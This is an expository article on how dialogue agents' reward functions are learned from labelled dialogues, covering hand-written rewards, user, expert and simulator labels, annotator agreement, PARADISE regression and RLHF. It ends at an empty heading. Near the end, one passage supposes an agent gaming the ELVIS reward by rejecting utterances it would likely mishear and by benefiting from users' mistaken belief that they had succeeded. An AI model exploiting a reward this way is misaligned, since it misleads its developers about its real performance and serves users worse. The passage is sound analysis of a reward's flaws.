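# Learning reward functions from annotated dialogues: how labels train dialogue agents, and why they are costly

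## What is a reward function for a dialogue agent, and why learn one from data?

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a user by voice or text. Some agents make small talk, while task-oriented agents help with errands such as finding a restaurant or checking a train time. Researchers built task-oriented telephone systems in the 1990s, and the language-model assistants of 2026 do the same work and much more. In both, part of the program chooses what to say next. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained that part by reinforcement learning. The program tries different responses, receives a number for how well the conversation went, and learns to use the responses that earned higher numbers more often.

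The rule that produces the number is the *reward function*. It is easy to write for a board game, because the rules settle who won. Conversations have no such rules. A designer can write a rough scoring rule by hand, or have people (or programs in their place) label example dialogues and then fit a model that predicts the labels of unlabeled dialogues. That model, the *reward model*, then supplies the number.

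### One call as a sequence of decisions

Suppose a caller wants a table for two at an expensive English restaurant in the centre of town. The call lasts six turns, where a turn is one utterance from the agent and the caller's answer. The agent greets the caller, who asks for an expensive English restaurant. The agent asks which part of town, and the caller says the centre. The line is poor, so the agent asks whether the caller wants English food, and the caller says yes. The agent names a restaurant, and the caller asks for a table for two at eight. The agent reads the booking back, and the caller agrees. The agent confirms the table, and the caller says goodbye.

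The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose its next move. After two turns of this call, it contains a price range, an area and a food type. The food type is uncertain because speech recognisers make mistakes. Many systems therefore keep a probability for each possible value, perhaps 0.7 for English and 0.2 for Spanish, and researchers call these probabilities together a belief state. *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 1999) treats the state, in principle, as the entire dialogue so far. The number of possible dialogues is unlimited, so in practice the paper uses a summary. For TOOT, a train-timetable system at AT&T Labs, one version of the state had six yes-or-no entries: whether the system had obtained the departure city, the arrival city, the date, the hour and the choice of morning or afternoon, and whether the caller had confirmed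 them all.

An *action* is what the agent does at a turn, such as asking for the area, confirming the food type, offering a restaurant or saying goodbye. In telephone systems, a separate component usually turns the chosen action into a sentence. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action, or gives each action a probability, in the agent's current state. A policy that confirms every doubtful value would produce the third turn of the call above. One that accepts the doubtful value would skip that turn and risk booking a Spanish restaurant.

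After each action comes a *reward*, a single number, positive or negative. The *return* is what the rewards add up to over the dialogue. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, write it as

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $T$ is the number of turns, $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ every turn counts in full; below 1, later rewards count for less. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, gives two readings of the discount. It favours shorter conversations, and it can stand for a chance of $1 - \gamma$ at every turn that the user hangs up. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is why an action that costs something at once,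 like the extra confirmation, can still be the right one.

### The usual rule, written by hand

Designers of task-oriented systems typically charge a small penalty for each turn and pay a large reward for success at the end. At Cambridge, where a good deal of the work of the 2010s took place, the numbers were 1 and 20. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, give the return, without a discount, as

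$$R = 20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N$$

where $N$ is the number of turns and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. The six-turn call above earns 20 − 6 = 14. A call that drags on for ten turns and ends without a table earns 0 − 10 = −10. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Casanueva and colleagues use, and the 20 arriving at the last turn, the successful call earns about 13.2, so discounting hardly matters at this length. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, describe a version in which failure costs a further 20. The failed call then scores −30.

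The rule builds in a judgement that one success is worth exactly twenty turns. Casanueva and colleagues cut dialogues off at 25 turns, so a dialogue in which the caller gets the table on turn 25 scores −5, slightly less than the −4 for one that fails on turn 4. Callers are unlikely to prefer the failed dialogue.

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the success reward is too high, training becomes insensitive to irritating habits, such as asking the caller to repeat, as long as the dialogue ends well. If it is too low, the agent may offer unsuitable places before it has found out what the caller wants. They trained policies for six domains on a *user simulator*, a program that simulates the user's side of the dialogue. They kept the penalty at 1 per turn and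 chose a new success reward for each domain based on how success and length traded off. For laptop shopping, the domain with the most search constraints, they raised it from 20 to 47. Task success rose from 44.6% to 54.6%, and the average dialogue grew from 7.5 turns to 8.7. For Cambridge restaurants, they lowered it to 14 and success fell from 88.8% to 86.2%, which they attribute to a failure of their selection method.

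In the laptop case, the larger reward for success seems to have made the training itself work better. Even when scored by the old rule, the new policy averages about 2.2 per dialogue, against 1.4 for the policy trained on that rule. The constants therefore both encode a preference and affect how well the policy learns, and a designer who adjusts them by hand cannot easily tell which effect caused a change.

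A decade earlier, Paek had called the reward function "perhaps the most hand-crafted aspect" of the reinforcement-learning approach to dialogue. He complained that designers almost always set it by intuition, even though the system's behaviour is very sensitive to it. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) quote the remark, without the "perhaps", in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* to argue for learning the function from dialogues that experts have scored.

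### Success without a known goal

To apply the rule, somebody has to establish whether the dialogue succeeded. This is simple in an experiment because the user's goal is known beforehand. A user simulator draws a goal at random, or a paid participant receives a set task, and the experimenter compares the goal with what the agent delivered. Su and colleagues count a dialogue as a success if the agent found a place that met the user's constraints and provided everything the user asked for about it, such as the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of the city. A member of the public who calls also has a goal, but only the caller knows it. If the log records that the agent booked an English restaurant, someone reading it cannot tell that the caller wanted a Spanish one and gave up correcting the agent.

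Asking the caller is an unreliable remedy. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, report that real users are often unwilling to stay on a call to give feedback, and that a user's judgment of success can differ from the result of checking the dialogue against the assigned task.

Even a perfect check of success would leave out much of what users care about. The hand-written rule also penalizes every turn equally, which may not match what users prefer. Singh and colleagues had survey responses from users for 146 dialogues with TOOT and 227 with ELVIS, a system for listening to email by phone. They based the reward on the survey and gave it only at the last turn. For TOOT, it was +1 if the user would use the system again, 0 for "maybe" and −1 for no. Longer TOOT dialogues had lower value, as the hand-written rule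 assumes. With ELVIS, each level of progress through the task seemed to have its own best length, and shorter or longer dialogues did worse. The analysis is small and exploratory, but the ELVIS result is not surprising, since users were listening to their email.

Paek gives the example of an airline's booking line. Someone buying a ticket wants to finish quickly, but someone exploring holiday prices may welcome a longer conversation, so a fixed penalty per turn suits only the buyer. Errors also differ in severity. A misunderstanding can do more harm than a false rejection, where the system discards something it heard correctly. For social chatbots, the length term becomes a reward instead of a penalty. Gao and colleagues describe XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose designers aimed for more turns per session because they measured engagement by conversation length.

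A designer could keep adding terms to the rule, such as one for repetition or one for tone. But each new term needs a weight, and designers have trouble guessing the weights. They can estimate them from labelled dialogues instead.

### From labels to a policy

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that come with answers. Here, each example consists of *features*, which are measured properties of a dialogue, and a *label*, which is the judgement the model should predict. Features might include the dialogue's length, the speech recogniser's confidence or the number of times the agent asked the caller to repeat. The model $f$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, turns the features $x$ into a prediction $f(x; \theta)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the predictions are close to the labels. The model succeeds if its predictions are also close on dialogues not used in training.

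What "close" means depends on the label. If the label is a number, such as a rating, the task is *regression*. A common measure of error is the mean squared error over $M$ labelled dialogues,

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( y_i - f(x_i; \theta) \right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of dialogue $i$. If a user rated a dialogue 5, a prediction of 4 adds 1 to the sum and a prediction of 2 adds 9, so large misses weigh heavily. If the label is a category, such as success or failure, the task is *classification*. The model then typically outputs a probability for each category, and training pushes up the probability of the correct one. Which of the two to use is partly a matter of choice. In their 2015 work Su and colleagues fitted the same simulated dialogues both ways, so that the call above could carry either the label "success" or the label 14.

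Supervised learning can train the policy without a reward, by copying what a good operator said in each state. Researchers do this, often to give the agent a reasonable start. But Casanueva and colleagues explain that it falls short because the recorded behaviour may not be the best, copying ignores how an action affects the rest of the dialogue, and the recordings may not cover the states the agent ends up in.

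With a learned reward, the route from conversations to a policy looks like this:

1. Collect dialogues between an existing agent and its users, who may be customers, paid participants or a simulator, and log every turn.
2. Label the dialogues, or some of them. El Asri and colleagues had experts give each dialogue in a subset a score between −1 and 1.
3. Compute the features. The 2015 system of Su and colleagues describes each turn by 617 numbers, 575 of them for the belief state.
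4. Fit the reward model by regression or classification, and check it on labelled dialogues kept aside for the purpose.
5. Train the policy. The agent holds new conversations, the reward model scores each one, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores.
6. Try the finished policy on people, whose verdict need not match the reward model's.

Much of the human effort goes into step 2, and the benefit comes in step 5. Ultes and colleagues ran 4,000 training dialogues for each of the policies in their final comparison. If people had to judge those dialogues, each policy would need its own 4,000 ratings. A reward model can be trained on one set of labels and reused across policies, at least as long as the new conversations resemble the labelled ones.

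### The same terms for language-model assistants

In a language-model assistant, one network handles most of the tasks that a telephone system divided among several components. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Partway through a conversation, the prompt contains all the text so far, so using the "entire dialogue" as the state, which was ideal but impractical in 1999, is now normal. The action is a whole reply instead of a choice from a short menu. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply.

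Rewards change too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) explains that the reward usually comes once per reply and that practitioners usually drop the discount. Liu and colleagues note that many methods also treat each prompt as independent of all the others. The return is then a single reward $r(x, y)$ for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and training seeks the policy whose replies have the highest expected reward. The agent on the restaurant call would then get no credit for its confirming question at turn three when the booking went right at turn six, unless whoever judged the question had the booking in mind.

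The steps from labels to policy are almost unchanged. In Lambert's outline, developers train a model that can follow a user's requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The typical label is a *preference pair*, which consists of two replies to the same conversation with a mark for the better one. Developers use comparisons because, according to Liu and colleagues, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A pretrained network now supplies the features that designers used to list. It turns the conversation and the reply into a long vector (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta), and in the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

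RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. This method works for much of mathematics and code, but it does not help when only the user can tell whether a conversation went well.

Work from 2026 has returned to multi-turn conversations. In *CM2* (2026), which deals with assistants that use software tools, the state is the full history, including the results of earlier tool calls, and an action is either another tool call or a final reply to the user. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the assistant replies based on the conversation history, a simulated user answers, and the resulting conversation yields a task reward, much as in the Cambridge experiments. The problem of the user's unrecorded goal has also returned. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026),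 such training requires inferring the value the user got from the exchange, such as how satisfied they were. A user who finds an answer incomplete may just rephrase the request and carry on, so the transcript contains no complaint to label.

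## Who or what supplies the labels, and how far can they be trusted?

A label can come from the user, from someone who reads or hears the conversation later, or from a program that compares the outcome with a known goal. These sources rely on different information and often disagree about the same call. Su and colleagues give an example in their 2016 paper. A paid participant was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The participant asked for an expensive place with English food, and the system suggested one called Cote. The participant asked for the phone number, heard it, and said goodbye. The participant rated the call a success because the system had provided everything they asked for. The check against the instructions counted it as a failure because the participant never got the address.

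The participant's verdict is a *subjective* label, and the check gives an *objective* one. Neither is exactly wrong, since the participant forgot part of the errand but the system answered every question correctly. Under the usual rule, a policy trained on the objective label would lose 20 points because the participant forgot, and it might learn to volunteer addresses, which a policy trained on the subjective label would have no reason to do.

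### The user's verdict and the task check

Users know what they wanted, including anything that changed during the call, and only they know how satisfied they are. But their ratings are noisy. Su and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each one, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" Some had forgotten what the task required, and some answered carelessly and inconsistently. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) point out in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that asking customers of a working service to rate every turn by voice or keypad makes the call longer, costs money and may put them off calling again.

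The task check tests a dialogue against the user's whole goal and nothing else. *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2020) describes one for an agent that serves tourists. The goal lists constraints (Thai food, the east of town, a table for four) and requests (the phone number and the address), and a program checks whether the finished dialogue meets both. The program always gives the same dialogue the same label, but it cannot detect that the agent was tiresome or that the user would have been just as happy with Vietnamese food.

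Some researchers keep only the dialogues on which the two labels agree. Su and colleagues had to collect about 700 dialogues to keep 500 this way. The filter removed dialogues whose outcome was open to dispute, often because the user reported success where the check found a failure, as in the Cote call. Over the last 100 of the 500 training dialogues, users rated 85.0% of calls successful for the agent trained on the filtered dialogues, against 90.7% for an agent that learned from every user's verdict. The comparison slightly favors the second agent, because it was trained on the same kind of verdict used to score both. A worse problem is that the filter can only be applied when the user's goal is known, which it never is outside an experiment.

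Automatic checks and people's judgements still often disagree about language-model agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. The automatic check compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. They judged 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent may fail the check by solving the problem in a valid way that the check does not recognise, or pass it by correctly refusing something the customer wanted. Some of the 70.6% probably comes from errors that later audits found in the benchmark's tasks and checks. But people's ratings of efficiency and overall quality were also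 almost the same whether the conversation passed or failed, so a reward model fitted to that check would learn very little about what customers thought of the service.

### Judges who were not on the call

An expert can instead rate the call from a recording. The expert knows how such systems usually fail and can take time, but has to guess at the caller's goal and mood. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker compared the two kinds of rater on 128 calls that 38 people made to a bus-information system in Pittsburgh. The callers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 as each call went on. The experts, advanced students of computer science and engineering, later scored the same 2,897 exchanges on the same scale.

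The usual measure for such comparisons is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the raters agree and $p_c$ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and a weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Between callers and experts the weighted kappa was 0.5, and the rank correlation was 0.66. By convention every call started at a rating of 5, which gave the two sets of ratings some common ground from the outset.

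The study also tested whether expert labels could replace the callers'. The best classifier trained on callers' ratings predicted the caller's exact score 50% of the time, averaged over the five possible scores. The same method trained on expert ratings did so 34% of the time. But the two ranked exchanges almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.59. Ultes and colleagues conclude that researchers should generally use expert ratings. The lower accuracy matters less for training a policy, because a reward that is uniformly one point too low still favours the same behaviour. But if the experts miss something that callers care about, a policy trained on their ratings isn't rewarded for learning it.

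Crowd workers are cheaper and easier to find than experts. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of using them. Workers can talk to the system and rate the conversation, or read an extract from someone else's conversation and rate a single reply for quality, fluency or appropriateness. In the second case, they do not know what the original user wanted or whether the reply helped, so a vague reply that fits almost any conversation can score well.

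Developers of language-model assistants mostly ask for comparisons between replies. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, crowd workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. Each worker was therefore both user and judge, and knew the purpose of the conversation. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, assuming that people who write well also judge well, and did not filter them by label quality.

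de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, looked at how people read such pairs. They took 1,000 comparisons from the Anthropic data and gave each to three new participants, who saw blurred text and had to move the mouse over it to read. The participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of the replies. In about half of the trials they went back to something they had already read, most often the reply they were about to choose. Those who reread agreed with each other more, while long reading times went with disagreement. If the original workers read in the same way, a mistake near the end of a long reply had less chance of affecting the label.

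### How often people agree

The Anthropic paper reports average agreement of about 63%, and calls it poor. The figure compares Anthropic's researchers with its crowd workers. Later papers sometimes cite it as agreement among the annotators themselves, as Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) do in *Human or Synthetic?*

Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so 63% is not far above chance. Suppose that one reply in each pair really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability $p$. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

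$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.76, so each judge would get about one label in four wrong. Alternatively, many pairs may have no better reply, and the judges may have different tastes. The agreement figure is consistent with both explanations, but they need different remedies. More labels per pair would average out careless errors, but if tastes differ, the average may suit nobody.

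How often labellers agree depends a good deal on the question. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers labelled the same 50 pairs of replies for helpfulness and agreed on 80%, a kappa of 0.58. On 50 pairs of summaries they agreed on 60%, a kappa of 0.21. With so few pairs, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, and colleagues who designed the study together probably agree more than strangers would. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has a cleaner comparison. Crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time when asked only about helpfulness and 66.5% when asked only about safety, but 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. To give an overall preference, each worker has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness, the same problem that designers of hand-written rewards faced.

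Recent figures for conversations of several turns are no better. Some are reported as Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows any number of raters. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) collected 20,962 ratings from 109 crowd workers on 467 conversations with recommender systems, and the average alpha was 0.436. The same questions had given 0.327 on an older dataset. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three outside raters judged whole conversations, many of them about 20 utterances long, and alpha stayed below 0.25 on every label. The paper attributes the low agreement to personal taste and to the length of the conversations, since ratings depended on which utterances each rater concentrated on.

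*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, had three raters state preferences between replies, and they agreed 57.6% of the time on average. One pair agreed only 49.1% of the time, with a kappa of −0.02, which is no better than chance. The same three people agreed 74.6% of the time on a separate yes-or-no judgement, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of their disagreement about preferences. None of these studies gave the same raters both short and long conversations, so they do not establish that length causes the disagreement. Even so, their results make it hard to treat one person's rating of a long conversation as the truth about it.

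### Users played by a program

A user simulator removes the need to ask people. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that researchers wanted one even when they had recordings, because recordings cover too few situations and cannot show how a caller would have answered a different question. A simulator can answer whatever the agent tries, as many times as training requires.

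A typical goal-driven simulator works like this, using the task from the Cote call:

1. Draw a goal. The program picks constraints and requests at random from the options in the restaurant database. Here, the constraints are English food and a high price, and the requests are the phone number and the address.
2. Answer the agent from the goal. If the agent asks about food, the simulator looks up the value and replies "English". It also keeps a list of what it still has to find out, so once the agent offers a restaurant, it asks for the phone number and then the address. Often there are no sentences at all. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the two programs exchanged coded actions such as "inform, food, Thai".
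3. Add recognition errors. At a chosen rate, another component replaces the answer with a wrong one, perhaps "Spanish", and attaches a confidence score. The agent receives only this version and has to decide whether to confirm it.
4. Check the goal. When the dialogue ends, the program compares what the agent delivered with the goal from step 1 and records success or failure.

The label in step 4 needs no human annotator, because the program wrote the goal. Su and colleagues used such labels to train a classifier that could then label real calls. But a simulator with a perfect list always asks for the address, so it would never produce the Cote call. The simulated data therefore leaves out the human behaviour that makes subjective and objective success conflict.

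Making the simulator more human is difficult. According to Schatzmann and colleagues, its replies should fit a goal, a memory and a set of preferences that recordings do not show. Each simulated caller should keep the same level of patience and expertise throughout a dialogue, while the callers as a group should vary as much as the public does. Researchers can estimate this behaviour from recorded dialogues, but the recordings are limited, so the model must be simple. They can also write rules by hand, which takes detailed knowledge of the domain.

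Li and colleagues object that this may defeat the purpose. A developer could write rules for the agent directly if the task is simple, and if it is complicated, rules for the user may be no easier to write. They instead trained an agent on recorded human dialogues, and it succeeded in 87.4% of test dialogues, compared with 81.7% for the best agent trained with a simulator. However, they still used a simulator to generate the test dialogues.

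### How closely language models imitate users

Language models have removed much of the work of building a simulator. A developer can write the goal into a prompt and tell the model to act as the customer. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train an assistant this way in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*. The model playing the user has task information hidden from the assistant, answers the assistant's questions and comments on its drafts. The result then gets an automatic score, such as the share of software tests that the finished program passes.

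Several studies from 2026 have measured how well such models stand in for people. Zhou and colleagues kept the agent and the 165 τ-bench tasks fixed and compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants. They scored similarity from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures, which were style, the amount of information per turn, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate and the ratings of the conversations. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and react calmly to errors, which made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators also rated the conversations more generously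 than people.

Simulated users can understate an agent's success as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with 39.0%. Sorting tasks by only five runs makes some movement towards the middle inevitable, but this is unlikely to explain all of the rise from zero to 30.8%. Over all levels, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 15.1 points for Americans. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so labels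 from this simulator would be much more accurate for some customers than for others. With the same agent, changing the model that played the user moved the success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Newer general models still do not write like users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested simulated conversations with three programs that classify users' messages as real or artificial. A conversation passed if at least one program classified it as real. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the prompted models, passed 10.2% of the time. Models trained on real users' messages sounded more natural but often strayed from the task or stopped before stating the whole goal. The researchers therefore trained a simulator with rewards for both sounding natural and staying on task, retraining a detector of artificial messages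 as the simulator improved. The new simulator's conversations were natural, complete and properly finished 46.2% of the time, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

Human judges cannot always tell simulated dialogues from real ones. *TRACER* (2026) showed annotators one of each and asked which was real. They chose correctly over 98% of the time when a general model had played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the model had been trained specifically to play users.

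Simulated users may object for different reasons than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) takes real conversations in which an assistant challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compares the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna objected after 27.1% of both. Luna's objections depended much more on whether the assistant's position was correct, and it sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken claim about black holes. The real user repeated the claim, but the simulated user corrected it. Challenges affected two Claude models more like they affected people, though these models objected far more often overall. Language models did all the labelling in this study, and with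 one alternative judge the gap between Luna and real users almost vanished, so its size is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a reward based on Luna's reactions would measure factual accuracy more than whether a user felt contradicted.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulated user matters for training. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same scoring method but different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, no detectable gain, although its training scores had risen. The assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. On a separate set of real requests, the two trained assistants differed most in creative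 writing, role play and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong regardless of who asked.

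## How does regression turn users' ratings into a reward?

Researchers can use a survey to measure callers' satisfaction and a log to measure how long they talked and how often the agent misheard them, but neither alone shows how much call length or mishearing matters to callers. Researchers had run into this problem by the mid-1990s, when they compared two train-timetable agents. One agent confirmed the cities it had heard by asking a yes-or-no question, while the other worked them into its next question. The first agent succeeded more often but took about twice as long, and nobody could tell which difference mattered more.

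Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed modelling user satisfaction as a weighted sum of task success and the dialogue's drawbacks, such as its length. They find the weights by linear regression on users' ratings. A researcher can then use the weights to score further dialogues without asking anyone to rate them.

### Success, costs and weights

PARADISE measures task success with kappa, the statistic that Ultes and colleagues used to compare callers with experts. Here $p_o$ is the share of values exchanged in the calls that match an answer key, and $p_c$ is the share that would match by chance:

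$$p_c = \sum_{i} \left(\frac{t_i}{T}\right)^2$$

where $t_i$ is the number of times value $i$ appears in the key and $T$ is the total number of values.

The paper illustrates this with hypothetical data in which two agents, A and B, each handle 100 calls. Each call involves four values: the departure city, the arrival city, morning or evening, and the train's departure time. Agent A gets 318 of its 400 values right and agent B gets 236, so $p_o$ is 0.795 for A and 0.59 for B. Both face the same tasks, so $p_c$ is 0.079 for both. Kappa, or $(p_o - p_c)/(1 - p_c)$, is then 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B.

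Researchers correct for chance so that they can compare agents with different tasks, since guessing between morning and evening is easier than guessing among four cities. Pooling all the values together weakens the correction, because it allows for unlikely mix-ups such as "Milano" for "morning". That lowers $p_c$ and inflates kappa, as the paper acknowledges. For the departure city alone, agent A's kappa is 0.70.

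The full model subtracts the costs $c_i$ from success:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i), \qquad \mathcal{N}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

The function $\mathcal{N}$ converts each measure to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average. If calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances becomes −0.83. This puts seconds, utterances and kappa on one scale, so a larger weight means a stronger link with satisfaction. The regression then finds the weights that minimize the mean squared error.

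A second invented data set shows the calculation. Sixteen users, eight per agent, give ratings between 1 and 6. The candidate predictors are kappa, the number of utterances, and the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. The number of utterances drops out because it carries almost the same information as the number of repairs (their correlation is 0.91). The result is

$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$$

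Agent A is better at the task, but it now averages −0.44 while agent B averages 0.44, because these users mind repairs more than they value success. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the users are hypothetical.

### The email experiment

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) used a fitted function of this kind as a reward for ELVIS, the telephone email system. Seventy-three people each called ELVIS three times from their office phones, producing 219 training dialogues. Each call involved two tasks, such as finding the time and place of a meeting in a message from Kim and then finding Lee's phone number in another message.

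During these calls, ELVIS randomly chose how to do three things. It could lead the conversation with narrow questions ("system initiative") or wait for requests such as "Read me my messages from Kim" ("mixed initiative"). It could summarise a folder by both sender and subject, use whichever of the two suited the folder, or ask the caller which to use. When several messages matched a request, it could list them and read the first, only list them, or list them and tell the caller what to say next. It kept each choice for the rest of the call to avoid confusing the caller.

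After each call, the user filled in a web survey. It asked whether ELVIS was easy to understand, understood the user, and behaved as expected. It also asked whether messages were easy to find, whether the pace was right, how sluggish ELVIS was, how it compared with touch-tone voicemail, and whether the user knew what to say and would use ELVIS regularly. Walker converted each answer to a number from 1 to 5 and added up the numbers. The paper lists nine questions but gives a range of 8 to 40 for the total, which fits eight questions.

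The system's log supplied the number of turns, silences, rejections, cancellations and requests for help. For two other measures, somebody had to work through the recordings by hand, marking where users had interrupted and comparing each utterance with what the recogniser made of it. The regression kept four measures:

$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%}$$

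- *Comp* is 1 if the user reported completing the task and 0 if not. Users also wrote down what they had found out, so Walker could have used kappa, but earlier results suggested that users' own impression of success predicted their satisfaction better.
- *MRS*, the mean recognition score, is based on the share of concepts that ELVIS understood. "Read my messages from Kim" has two concepts, so an agent that catches only "read" gets 0.5. The score also takes rejections into account.
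- *BargeIn%* is the number of times the user interrupted ELVIS, divided by the number of utterances in the dialogue.
- *Rejection%* is the number of times ELVIS told the user it had not understood, divided in the same way.

All four are normalised as in PARADISE, and together they account for 39% of the variance in satisfaction. When Walker repeatedly fitted the function to 90% of the dialogues and tested it on the rest, it explained 38% of the variance in the test dialogues. The function is therefore not overfitted, though it leaves most of the variance in satisfaction unexplained.

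Of the four measures, only the rejection rate comes straight from the log. The other three require someone to question the user or listen to the recording, so scoring new calls with this function would save less work than PARADISE was meant to save.

### Scoring one call

Suppose that in a call of 20 utterances, the user interrupts six times, ELVIS rejects two utterances, the recognition score is 0.67, and the user reports success. The averages below come from Walker's training dialogues. The paper does not give standard deviations, so those for the last three measures are invented. Comp's standard deviation follows from its average, because Comp can only be 0 or 1.

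| Measure | This call | Average | Standard deviation | Normalised | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comp | 1 | 0.85 | 0.36 | +0.42 | 0.27 | +0.11 |
| MRS | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.15 | −1.00 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| BargeIn% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | +1.00 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Rejection% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +1.00 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Performance | | | | | | −0.37 |

The predicted satisfaction is about a third of a standard deviation below average, mostly because of poor recognition. The two rejections, in which ELVIS told the user it had not understood, raise the predicted score. Without them, and with everything else the same, it would be −0.67.

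The recognition score already counts rejections, so the weight of 0.15 on rejections compares calls with equal recognition scores. Among those calls, the ones with more rejections probably had fewer misunderstandings, where ELVIS acted on something the user had not said. Users may well prefer repeating themselves to being misunderstood, which would make the positive weight a sensible description of the recorded calls. This explanation is an inference from the equation, and Walker did not test it.

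The function is less sensible as a reward. An agent that could decide when to reject an utterance would gain by rejecting whatever it was likely to mishear anyway, since this would barely lower its recognition score. It would also gain whenever users believed they had finished, even if they had written down the wrong phone number. It would not be rewarded for brevity, because the function has no term for length. ELVIS could hardly exploit these flaws, because its handling of rejections was fixed and it controlled only initiative, summaries and reading, but an agent with more freedom might.

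### From the score to a policy

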